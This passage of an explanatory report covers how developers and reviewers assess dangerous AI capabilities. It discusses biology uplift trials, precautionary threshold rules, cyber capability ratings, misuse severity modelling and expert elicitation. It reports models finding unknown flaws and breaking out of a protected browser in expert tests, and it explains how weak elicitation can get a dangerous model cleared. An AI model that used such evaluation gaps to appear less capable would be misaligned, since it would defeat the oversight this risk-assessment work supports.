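The opposite error occurs when a model does well on written tests but the hard part of the attack is something those tests don't measure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience a series of problems to solve on a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The experts had used the internet but no AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

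The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so even this large gain probably understates what a skilled user could get from them. But nobody in the study had to keep cells alive or notice a contaminated sample, so a reviewer who scored capability gain from these results alone could rate a model highly even if its users would fail in the laboratory.

Better test questions can reduce the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks that uses raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily work. But the only direct way to find out whether a model helps people in a laboratory is to run a trial in which people use it there.

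### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI might differ from those who don't. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models.

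The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers defined three of these (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) as the core sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

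In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

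The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The cell culture result was close to significant, and became significant when the researchers included only the 128 people with good attendance. Since they compared several tasks, one significant result is weak evidence. The AI group also got further through the work, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

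Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned before the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might instead reduce the chance of success by about a quarter. They estimated the probability of some benefit at 85.5%.

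The trial neither shows nor rules out an important effect, because its results are compatible with both no effect and a doubling. For completion of the core sequence alone, the ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results make a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, unlikely for these users and the models of that summer.

### Why the trial could easily miss a doubling

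The power of a trial is the probability that it will find a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Suppose AI doubles the completion rate from 6% to 12%, and a trial has 75 people in each group. On average, 4.5 people will finish in one group and 9 in the other, a gap of 6 percentage points. But with so few people finishing, the observed gap varies a lot by chance. Its standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

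√(0.06 × 0.94/75 + 0.12 × 0.88/75) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. In a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed gap must be at least

1.96 × √(2 × 0.09 × 0.91/75) ≈ 0.092,

or 9.2 points, where 0.09 is the average of the two completion rates. The trial therefore needs a gap 3.2 points larger than the true one, which is about 0.7 standard errors. On a normal distribution, this happens about 25% of the time. Three out of four such trials would find no significant difference even though AI had doubled the completion rate.

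A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, needs a smaller gap to count as significant and raises the power to about 36%. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test and report the same 36% for a nearly identical case, a doubling of the odds. With the two-sided test, a trial would need about 360 people in each group to reach the conventional 80% power, nearly five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

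The trial had less statistical power than the researchers had planned. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, in which case 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Cell culture was easier than expected, but the other tasks were much harder than almost anyone had expected.

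### What the trial says about newer models

Real attackers would face some difficulties that the trial's participants did not, and would be less successful as a result. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, while an attacker would have to find equipment and materials. The participants also worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified, and never had to combine the steps into one project.

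Other features could make the trial underestimate the danger. Many participants may not have learned to use the models well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. However, people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so more practice might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

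In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found another reason by reading the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the cloning task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA on a computer before assembling them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most people failed because of the manual work.

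However, many of the 56 requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual work could be as high as 41%. The models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This doesn't prove novices would now succeed more often, and no laboratory trial of similar size seems to have tested 2026 models. But a reviewer who cited the 2025 result to clear a new model would risk a false negative.

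Trials like this are also too slow to inform most releases. According to METR, developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model that it hosts itself. This wouldn't work for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

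### Treating a threshold as reached when nobody can rule it out

With evidence this uncertain, a developer's policy for inconclusive tests matters a lot. The developer could require stronger safeguards only if the evidence shows that a model has reached the threshold, or require them unless the evidence shows that it hasn't.

Suppose the threshold is a doubling of novices' success on a typical task, and the only evidence is the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A developer that wants proof of danger would clear the models because most of the interval is below 2, while one that wants proof of safety would flag them because the interval extends above 2. If the threshold were a tripling, both developers would clear them.

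Anthropic followed the more cautious rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the relevant threshold. It had made that determination for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not yet do so for Opus 4. The company therefore added filters against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and made the model's weights harder to steal. It acknowledged that these measures might sometimes affect legitimate requests, and said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

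OpenAI applied the rule in February 2026 to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to pass all three of its cyber tests. OpenAI rated the model High while saying that it had no definitive evidence of High capability. Part of the case for the rating was weak. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had lacked the required consistency, but it scored 87% on CVE-Bench, compared with 90% for the new model. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, that is a difference of about three attempts in 102, which could easily be chance.

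An outside test suggested that the rating may have been too high. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was good at narrow, well-defined tasks but didn't complete any of the longer scenarios in the company's CyScenarioBench test. Irregular described the High rating as a conservative choice. That choice disadvantaged some users, because OpenAI's monitors sent suspicious requests to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the company expected this to affect a very small share of traffic.

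By OpenAI's own assessment, the suspicion was right for GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of test results, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, it still described its evidence as preliminary (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

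On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. In the replacement for ExploitBench, Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it had also broken out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, it would have worked on a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with additional safeguards, and warned that these could slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence.

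The rule reduces false negatives, because an inconclusive test no longer clears a dangerous model. But it increases false positives, because some models that developers can't clear are harmless. A false positive does less harm if the developer adds filters than if it withholds the model.

The rule also changes a developer's incentives. If reviewers need proof of danger, a developer can get a model cleared by testing it badly, whereas if they need proof of safety, poor tests leave the model flagged, giving the developer a reason to improve them. But this works only if reviewers recognise that the tests are poor. If they mistake weak elicitation for a lack of capability, they will clear the model anyway.

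### What counts as ruling it out

The rule would flag every model if taken literally, because no number of failed attempts proves that a model can't do something. Developers therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model can help with known chemical and biological weapons but hasn't reached the higher threshold for novel ones. The reason given is that Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that, in Anthropic's judgment, kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below that threshold.

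That argument gets harder to make as the results improve. In November 2026 Anthropic reported an exercise in which biology experts worked with its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model was below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz agreed but asked what result would have changed the decision. A developer that hasn't set a cutoff in advance can treat each new model as only a modest improvement on the last and never conclude that one has reached the threshold.

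## Estimating severity when there are few cases of misuse

A capability test measures what a model can do, but reviewers must also estimate how much harm its misuse would cause. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate. The harm also depends on what the attacker wants, which target they choose and how the damage spreads.

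Reviewers would normally estimate severity from past cases, but the worst kinds of misuse have hardly any. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Yet Righetti also estimates that epidemics started by lone attackers account for about 2,000 expected deaths a year, before any further help from AI. The two figures are compatible because Righetti puts the chance of such an epidemic at about 0.15% a year, and at that rate 93% of 50-year periods would pass without one.

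### Why there are so few cases to count

Past cases can mislead reviewers for several reasons, which don't all bias an estimate in the same direction.

| Reason | Likelihood estimated from past cases | Severity estimated from past cases |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is new | Too low | Too low |
| Misuse goes unreported | Too low | Often too high |
| Safeguards stop attempts | Too low for a release without them | Too low for a release without them |
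| Attackers learn | Too low | Too low |
| Defences improve | Too high | Too high |
| The worst harms are rare | Little affected | Usually too low |

If a model has a novel capability, the attackers in every earlier case worked without it. Reviewers who rely on those cases to estimate severity are assuming that the capability makes no difference, but whether it does is what they are trying to find out.

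Some misuse never becomes public, and police may keep quiet about plots they have stopped. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the US this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists thought the true rate of intended attacks was above ten a year, more than 30 times as high.

Missing reports can make the average case look worse than it is, because small cases are reported less often than large ones. Suppose criminals use a model for 100 frauds. Ninety cost the victim $10,000 each, and ten cost $1 million each. Victims report all the large frauds but only one in ten of the small ones. The record then contains 19 frauds with an average cost of about $531,000, although the true average is $109,000. The recorded total is still close to the true total, at $10.1 million instead of $10.9 million, because the large frauds account for most of the loss.

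A hosted model's low number of recorded misuse cases is partly due to its filters. If the filters stop nine attempts in ten, a model with two successful attacks on record would have had about twenty without them. The record is a fair guide to the next hosted release with similar filters, but a poor one to what would happen if the developer published the weights.

Attackers also get better with practice. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, failed several times to produce biological agents such as anthrax before it turned to sarin gas, so anyone who judged the group by its early failures would have underestimated it. Attackers imitate each other too. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that individuals inspired by a group but not connected to it carried out half of them.

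Defenders also learn. A software flaw may cause great damage in its first month and little once companies have patched it, so an estimate of later losses based on early ones would be too high. Righetti expects that societies would respond similarly after the first few biological attacks. Nobody knows how large these biases are, so reviewers can't assume that they cancel out.

### What 20 harmless releases can show

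Suppose a developer has released 20 comparable models and none has led to severe misuse. This doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If each release has the same independent chance *p* of leading to severe misuse, the chance that all 20 turn out harmless is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

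A rate of about 14% per release is therefore the highest that this standard doesn't rule out, though it isn't the best guess. Dividing 3 by the number of releases gives a quick approximation, which is 15% here. A developer would need about 300 harmless releases to bring the limit down to 1%.

The calculation depends on which earlier models count as comparable. Suppose the new model might help somebody carry out a certain attack, but only 5 of the 20 earlier models could have helped with it. The other 15 couldn't have helped, whatever people tried, so they provide no evidence.

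| Comparable releases, none misused | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 0 | 100% |

A novel capability has no comparable releases by definition, so the bottom row applies and the record sets no upper limit on the rate. A developer who wants a lower figure can get one by counting more releases as comparable. Adding 40 small models that could never have helped an attacker would reduce the limit from 14% to 5% without making anyone safer.

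Releases also have to be comparable in their safeguards, how widely people can use them and how long they have been available. A model released last month has had little time to be misused. If all 20 models use the same filter, the releases aren't independent, because somebody who finds a way around it could misuse all of them.

Unreported misuse raises the limit further. If outsiders notice only half of all severe misuse, the 14% limit applies only to the misuse they would notice, and the limit on the true rate is about 28%.

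### Harms that follow a power law

Even if reviewers knew how often misuse succeeds, they would still have to estimate how bad it would be. Most epidemics are small and a few are enormous, unlike adult heights, which cluster around an average. Righetti draws on a 2021 study by Marani and colleagues, who found that the sizes of epidemics since 1600 follow a Pareto distribution, a type of power law.

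In a Pareto distribution with minimum harm *m*, the chance that an event causes more than *x* in harm is (*m*/*x*)^*α*. A smaller exponent *α* makes large events more common. If *α* is above 1, the mean harm is *αm*/(*α* − 1), so when *α* is close to 1, a modest change in it can change the mean greatly.

| | *α* = 1.5 | *α* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 3 times the minimum | 11 times the minimum |
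| Chance of more than 1,000 times the minimum | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Share of expected harm from events that large | 3% | 50% |

If the smallest attack that counts causes $1 million in damage, the mean damage per attack is $3 million with the first exponent and $11 million with the second. An attack is about 16 times as likely to cause more than $1 billion in damage with the second exponent as with the first.

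With an exponent of 1.1, the most harmful one in 2,000 attacks accounts for half of the expected harm. About 95% of the time, a record of 100 attacks would contain no attack that harmful, and its average harm would probably be much too low an estimate. If the record did include one, the average would probably be much too high.

Reviewers also need a fairly long record to tell which exponent is right. The standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly *α* divided by the square root of the number of cases. With 20 cases and a true exponent of 1.5, the standard error is about 0.34, so reviewers could easily get an estimate of 1.1 by chance. They would need about 56 cases for the gap between 1.1 and 1.5 to reach two standard errors.

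If the exponent is 1 or less, the formula has no finite mean. Real harm has a limit, such as the number of people alive, but the estimated mean then depends heavily on the limit reviewers choose. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply a mean of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduces the mean to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

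### Borrowing frequencies from other events

When there are no past cases of the misuse, reviewers can estimate a frequency from a reference class, which is a group of sufficiently similar past events. Righetti looked at several kinds of plot to estimate how often somebody who could make a virus would also overcome the practical obstacles, such as avoiding detection.

| Reference class | Successes | Success rate |
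|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | 263 of 581 | 45% |
| Those by individuals | 21 of 82 | 26% |
| Those involving biological agents | 26 of 130 | 20% |
| Those by individuals and involving biological agents | 10 of 48 | 21% |
| Sophisticated, high-value heists | 18 of 23 | 78% |
| Plots to assassinate a US president that at least injured the target | 2 of 32 | 6% |

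A narrower class of cases is more relevant but smaller. Even if the database is complete, 10 successes in 48 attempts give a 95% interval of about 12% to 34% for the success rate. The database is probably missing more failures than successes, because failures are harder to observe, and this would make the rate too high. The rate could also be too low for attempts that need only ordinary laboratory equipment, because some of the materials in these cases may have been harder to obtain.

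Righetti uses the last two rows as bounds. The heist crews had more resources than a lone attacker, and people are more likely to write case studies of heists that succeeded, so 78% is probably too high. Presidents have exceptional security, so 6% is probably too low. Using bounds seems better than averaging all the rows, since the average would depend on how many poor comparisons the reviewers happened to think of.

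### From a laboratory result to expected deaths

Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. The report's main aim is to turn a capability result into an estimate of risk. It covers one threat, an epidemic that is started by a lone attacker and kills more than 10,000 people within three years. A "lone attacker" can be up to five people, as long as they aren't acting under the direction of a terrorist organisation or a state. The estimates leave out larger groups, governments and other weapons.

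The model multiplies six numbers, four of which vary with education. The other two are the chance that a release starts an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20%, and the number of deaths if it does, which is 2.5 million in the model. The number of deaths is the severity, and the other five numbers together give the likelihood. The next table shows the four that vary with education, with arrows for what changes if AI systems become able to coach people through laboratory work and planning. STEM means science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

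| | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who could overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share who would be caught, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.)

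At baseline, 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 gives about 20,000 PhDs who could carry out an attack. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the chance of an attack is 0.6% a year. The other two groups add 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying the total of 0.8% by the 20% chance that an attack causes an epidemic gives a 0.16% chance of an epidemic each year. Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each number at random from its plausible range, gives 0.15%, with a 90% interval of 0.02% to 1.4%.

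The AI scenario assumes two hypothetical test results. In a randomised trial, access to AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. In a second trial, graduates use AI to produce attack plans that a panel of judges rates satisfactory. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models on similar tasks and found no such gain, though it was too small to rule one out.

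In this scenario, the number of people who could carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. It would be hard to tell this scenario from the baseline using a 50-year record, because even at 1.05% a year, 59% of 50-year periods would contain no epidemic.

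Righetti estimates that, of the would-be attackers willing to spend a month on an attempt, about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. A model could therefore raise the overall success rate much more by helping people who would otherwise quit than by helping only the most persistent.

The least reliable number is probably the share of people who would try. Past attempts to obtain weapons of mass destruction suggest about 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates a year, while publicly listed plots against US presidents suggest about 0.1. A calculation based on how many people hold extreme beliefs gives a figure as low as 0.00002. Some answers in a forecasting survey were as high as 100, although Righetti suspects those respondents misread the question. Righetti settled on 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3.

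The final result is proportional to these rates, so if all three groups were ten times as likely to try, the baseline chance would be 1.6% a year. No test of an AI model can measure how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information may be able to narrow the range.

The AI scenario also assumes that STEM graduates and others become twice as willing to try once they know that AI makes success more likely. This assumption is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and it accounts for nearly half of the increase in risk. Without it, the multiplication above gives 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%.

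Righetti also thinks there is only weak evidence on whether a known virus would spread. The 20% chance of an epidemic is the rounded product of a 40% chance that suitable viruses are already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one and an 80% chance that it then spreads widely. These three judgements rest partly on private conversations.

Changing one number at a time can hide how much expected deaths rise when several numbers change together. If Righetti raises only STEM graduates' laboratory success to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the share of graduates willing to try rises, to one per million, they stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

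Multiplying the numbers also ignores any dependence between them, and Touzet and colleagues complain that published risk estimates often overlook this. People who succeed at difficult laboratory work may be unusually capable or determined, which would also help them with the practical obstacles. Righetti raises the success rate for novices for this reason, but bases the adjustment on judgement.

Severity matters more in a second scenario, in which AI also helps people discover new viruses. Righetti raises deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million and the chance that a release causes an epidemic from 20% to 30%. The annual chance of an epidemic increases only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

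The baseline figure of 2,000 expected deaths is the median of the simulated results, with a 90% interval of 146 to 35,000. If the logarithms of these results follow a bell curve, the mean is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000, because a few very large values pull it up. Reviewers comparing expected losses need the mean. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave similar medians, but they had read a draft first, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

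Given these uncertainties, the model is most useful for finding the source of disagreements. Two reviewers who disagree about a release can check whether they differ about laboratory skill, which a trial could measure, or about how many people want to start an epidemic, which it couldn't.

### What incident databases can supply

Another source of evidence is harm that AI systems have already caused. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines two databases that rely mainly on news reports. At the time, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and a monitor run by the OECD, an international economic organisation, held 9,218.

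Such databases provide a lower bound on the true harm, but the bound may be very low. For an incident to be included, somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the incident has to fit the database's definitions. If each of these six steps let through 70% of the cases that reached it, the database would contain only about 12% of all cases.

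Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database, the minimum count rose from 2 in 2024 to 10,014 in 2025, but almost all of the rise came from two entries that each summarised many cases. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. They estimated from figures on chatbot use that there were about 4 million such conversations that year.

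The databases don't record exposure, which is the number of opportunities for harm, so a rise in incidents doesn't necessarily mean that a system has become more dangerous. For example, reported crashes of self-driving cars in the US rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the cars also drove more than three times as far, an estimated 187 million miles compared with 57 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5.

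For deliberate misuse, exposure would be the number of attempts, and attackers don't report those. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies were becoming more harmful. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Breaches made up 87% of recorded incidents at the large companies in the first year and 96% in the second, probably because companies deal with failed attacks internally. The researchers concluded that the evidence didn't support an answer.

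If reviewers have a reporting rate, they can use it to scale up a lower bound. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud in the US complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, so the true number of victims would be about 20 times the number of complaints. But these surveys predate AI-generated scams, and victims may now report more or less often.

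An incident database can show that a severity estimate is too low but not that it is too high, because it provides only a lower bound. For a novel capability with no recorded incidents, that bound is zero, so it doesn't help estimate severity.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Reviewers may combine all this evidence and arrive at a tiny probability of disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that such a figure is the probability of disaster assuming the reasoning behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may be flawed, or someone may have miscalculated. If the chance of such an error is much higher than the calculated probability, the figure is suspect.

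Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose reviewers calculate a one in a billion chance of disaster, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in 10 million to the total probability of disaster, which is a hundred times the probability the reviewers calculated. Even if a more refined calculation gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

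Ord and colleagues tested their argument on risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) takes up that argument and reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure they had not made a mistake.

Careful review can miss mistakes. Righetti's report went through double-blind peer review, but its text puts novices' chance of overcoming the practical obstacles at 50%, while its tables use 26% or 33%. In the AI scenario, the multiplication above gives an annual chance of 2.0% with the 50% rate and 1.1% with the 26% rate. This difference matters little for an estimate that already ranges from 0.15% to 12.75%. A similar mistake in an argument that the chance of disaster is one in a billion could matter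 far more if it hid a more likely way for the disaster to happen.

The argument is limited because it requires an estimate of the chance of disaster if the reasoning is flawed, and there may be no better evidence for that number than for the original one. Flawed reasoning can also still reach a true conclusion. If the chance of disaster is one in a billion even when the reasoning is flawed, the flaw makes no practical difference.

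Reviewers can also raise this objection against any reassuring argument, however good, so it isn't enough on its own to justify withholding a model. It applies to alarming arguments too, although when an estimated probability is tiny, the true probability can be much higher but only slightly lower.

A second, independent argument helps. If each argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But two arguments that rely on the same capability test aren't independent, because poor elicitation would undermine both.

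### Stating a range, or declining to give a figure

Reviewers can avoid false precision by giving a range. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when historical data are scarce. It also recommends that assessors document the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, because one wrong assumption may invalidate the whole assessment.

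From Righetti's numbers, reviewers could say with 90% confidence that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. They would add that this assumes natural epidemics are a fair guide and the attacker uses a known virus. They would also say what would change the range. For example, if AI could help people discover new viruses, Righetti's upper figure would rise to 100 million.

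It is better to state severity separately from likelihood. Two thousand expected deaths a year could mean 2,000 deaths every year or a one in 1,000 chance each year of 2 million deaths, and a government would prepare differently for each. Righetti compares the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year in the AI scenario with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured. But in about 99 years out of 100 no such epidemic would occur, and if one did, it would probably kill far more than 12,000 people.

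Panels of experts can supply missing numbers, but combining their answers into a single range too early can hide disagreement. In the survey that Righetti used, respondents were split over whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could cause an epidemic. A range centred between the two views would represent neither, so reviewers should give an estimate for each.

Sometimes the range is so wide that reviewers should decline to give a figure. Mengesha and colleagues do so when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, or when experts can't agree. They devised the rule for tracking harm over time, but reviewers could also apply it to Righetti's baseline. The annual chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70, so reviewers could report it. Expected deaths run from 146 to 35,000, a factor of about 240, so they would not give a figure. The deaths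 from a single epidemic range from 100,000 to 10 million, which is exactly at the limit.

This rule rewards overconfidence, because reviewers who are very uncertain can publish a figure only if they give too narrow a range. Reviewers should therefore have to show where both ends of their range come from.

Declining to give a figure also does not mean that the risk is zero. Reviewers can still report any lower bound and say which way the evidence is likely to be biased. They can also compare the range with the line, as with the laboratory trial's interval. Righetti's entire baseline interval would be above a line of 100 expected deaths a year, but a line of 1,000 would fall inside it.

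## Asking experts for numbers

Reviewers who have too few past cases to calculate from can ask specialists to estimate the missing numbers. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for doing this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. Each expert has to write down a number before hearing what the others think.

### How the procedure works

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how to apply expert elicitation to AI. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They first split a harm into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They then split the chance of success into the steps of the attack, such as getting into a company's network and stealing its data.

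Experts then estimate how each number would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability. For example, how likely is a criminal group to develop a certain type of malware if it has full access to a model that can solve a given coding task but none harder? A task counts as solved if the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten.

In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see the rest of the group's answers, and answer again. SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert studies the question and makes a first estimate alone. The group then discusses the answers, everyone makes a second estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree.

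For each question, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Asking for confidence separately is supposed to reduce overconfidence. It also lets the organisers compare ranges, since an expert who is 50% sure of a range of 20% to 40% is less certain than one who is 90% sure of the same range.

An expert's best guess is usually the value they consider most likely, which can be well below the average. Organisers often correct for this by fitting a curve to the answers. One common curve, the PERT distribution, has a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. If an attack most likely costs $2 million but could cost anything from $1 million to $15 million, the mean is (1 + 8 + 15)/6 = $4 million, twice the best guess.

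### How much weight each expert gets

The simplest way to combine the answers is to give every expert equal weight, but the result depends on the kind of average. If five experts put an annual risk at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%. If the line for flagging a model is 1%, reviewers would flag this one using the mean but clear it using the median. The mean is high mostly because of the expert who said 10%, and the median would be the same if that expert had said 1%.

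The risk analyst Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. If the expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the true answers over many questions should fall between the low and high values. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get results at least as far from the expected pattern as this expert's.

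Suppose there are 20 test questions. One true answer should fall below the expert's range, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the range. An expert with exactly this pattern gets a calibration score of 1. An overconfident expert with a pattern of 4, 6, 6 and 4, whose ranges miss eight answers instead of two, scores about 0.006. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how informative the ranges are, so nobody can get a high weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. But even if the overconfident expert's ranges were three times as informative as the first expert's, the overconfident expert would get less than 2% of the two experts' combined weight.

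The method works only if people who do well on the test questions also do well on the real one. Someone who can accurately estimate how many ransomware attacks happened last year may be no better than anyone else at predicting what criminals will do with a new capability.

### From hacking puzzles to attack success

SaferAI first tried IDEA in a two-hour online workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Cybersecurity experts considered only one step of a criminal group's attack on a large US company, in which the group develops and installs malware after a targeted phishing email has worked. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of success at this step without AI.

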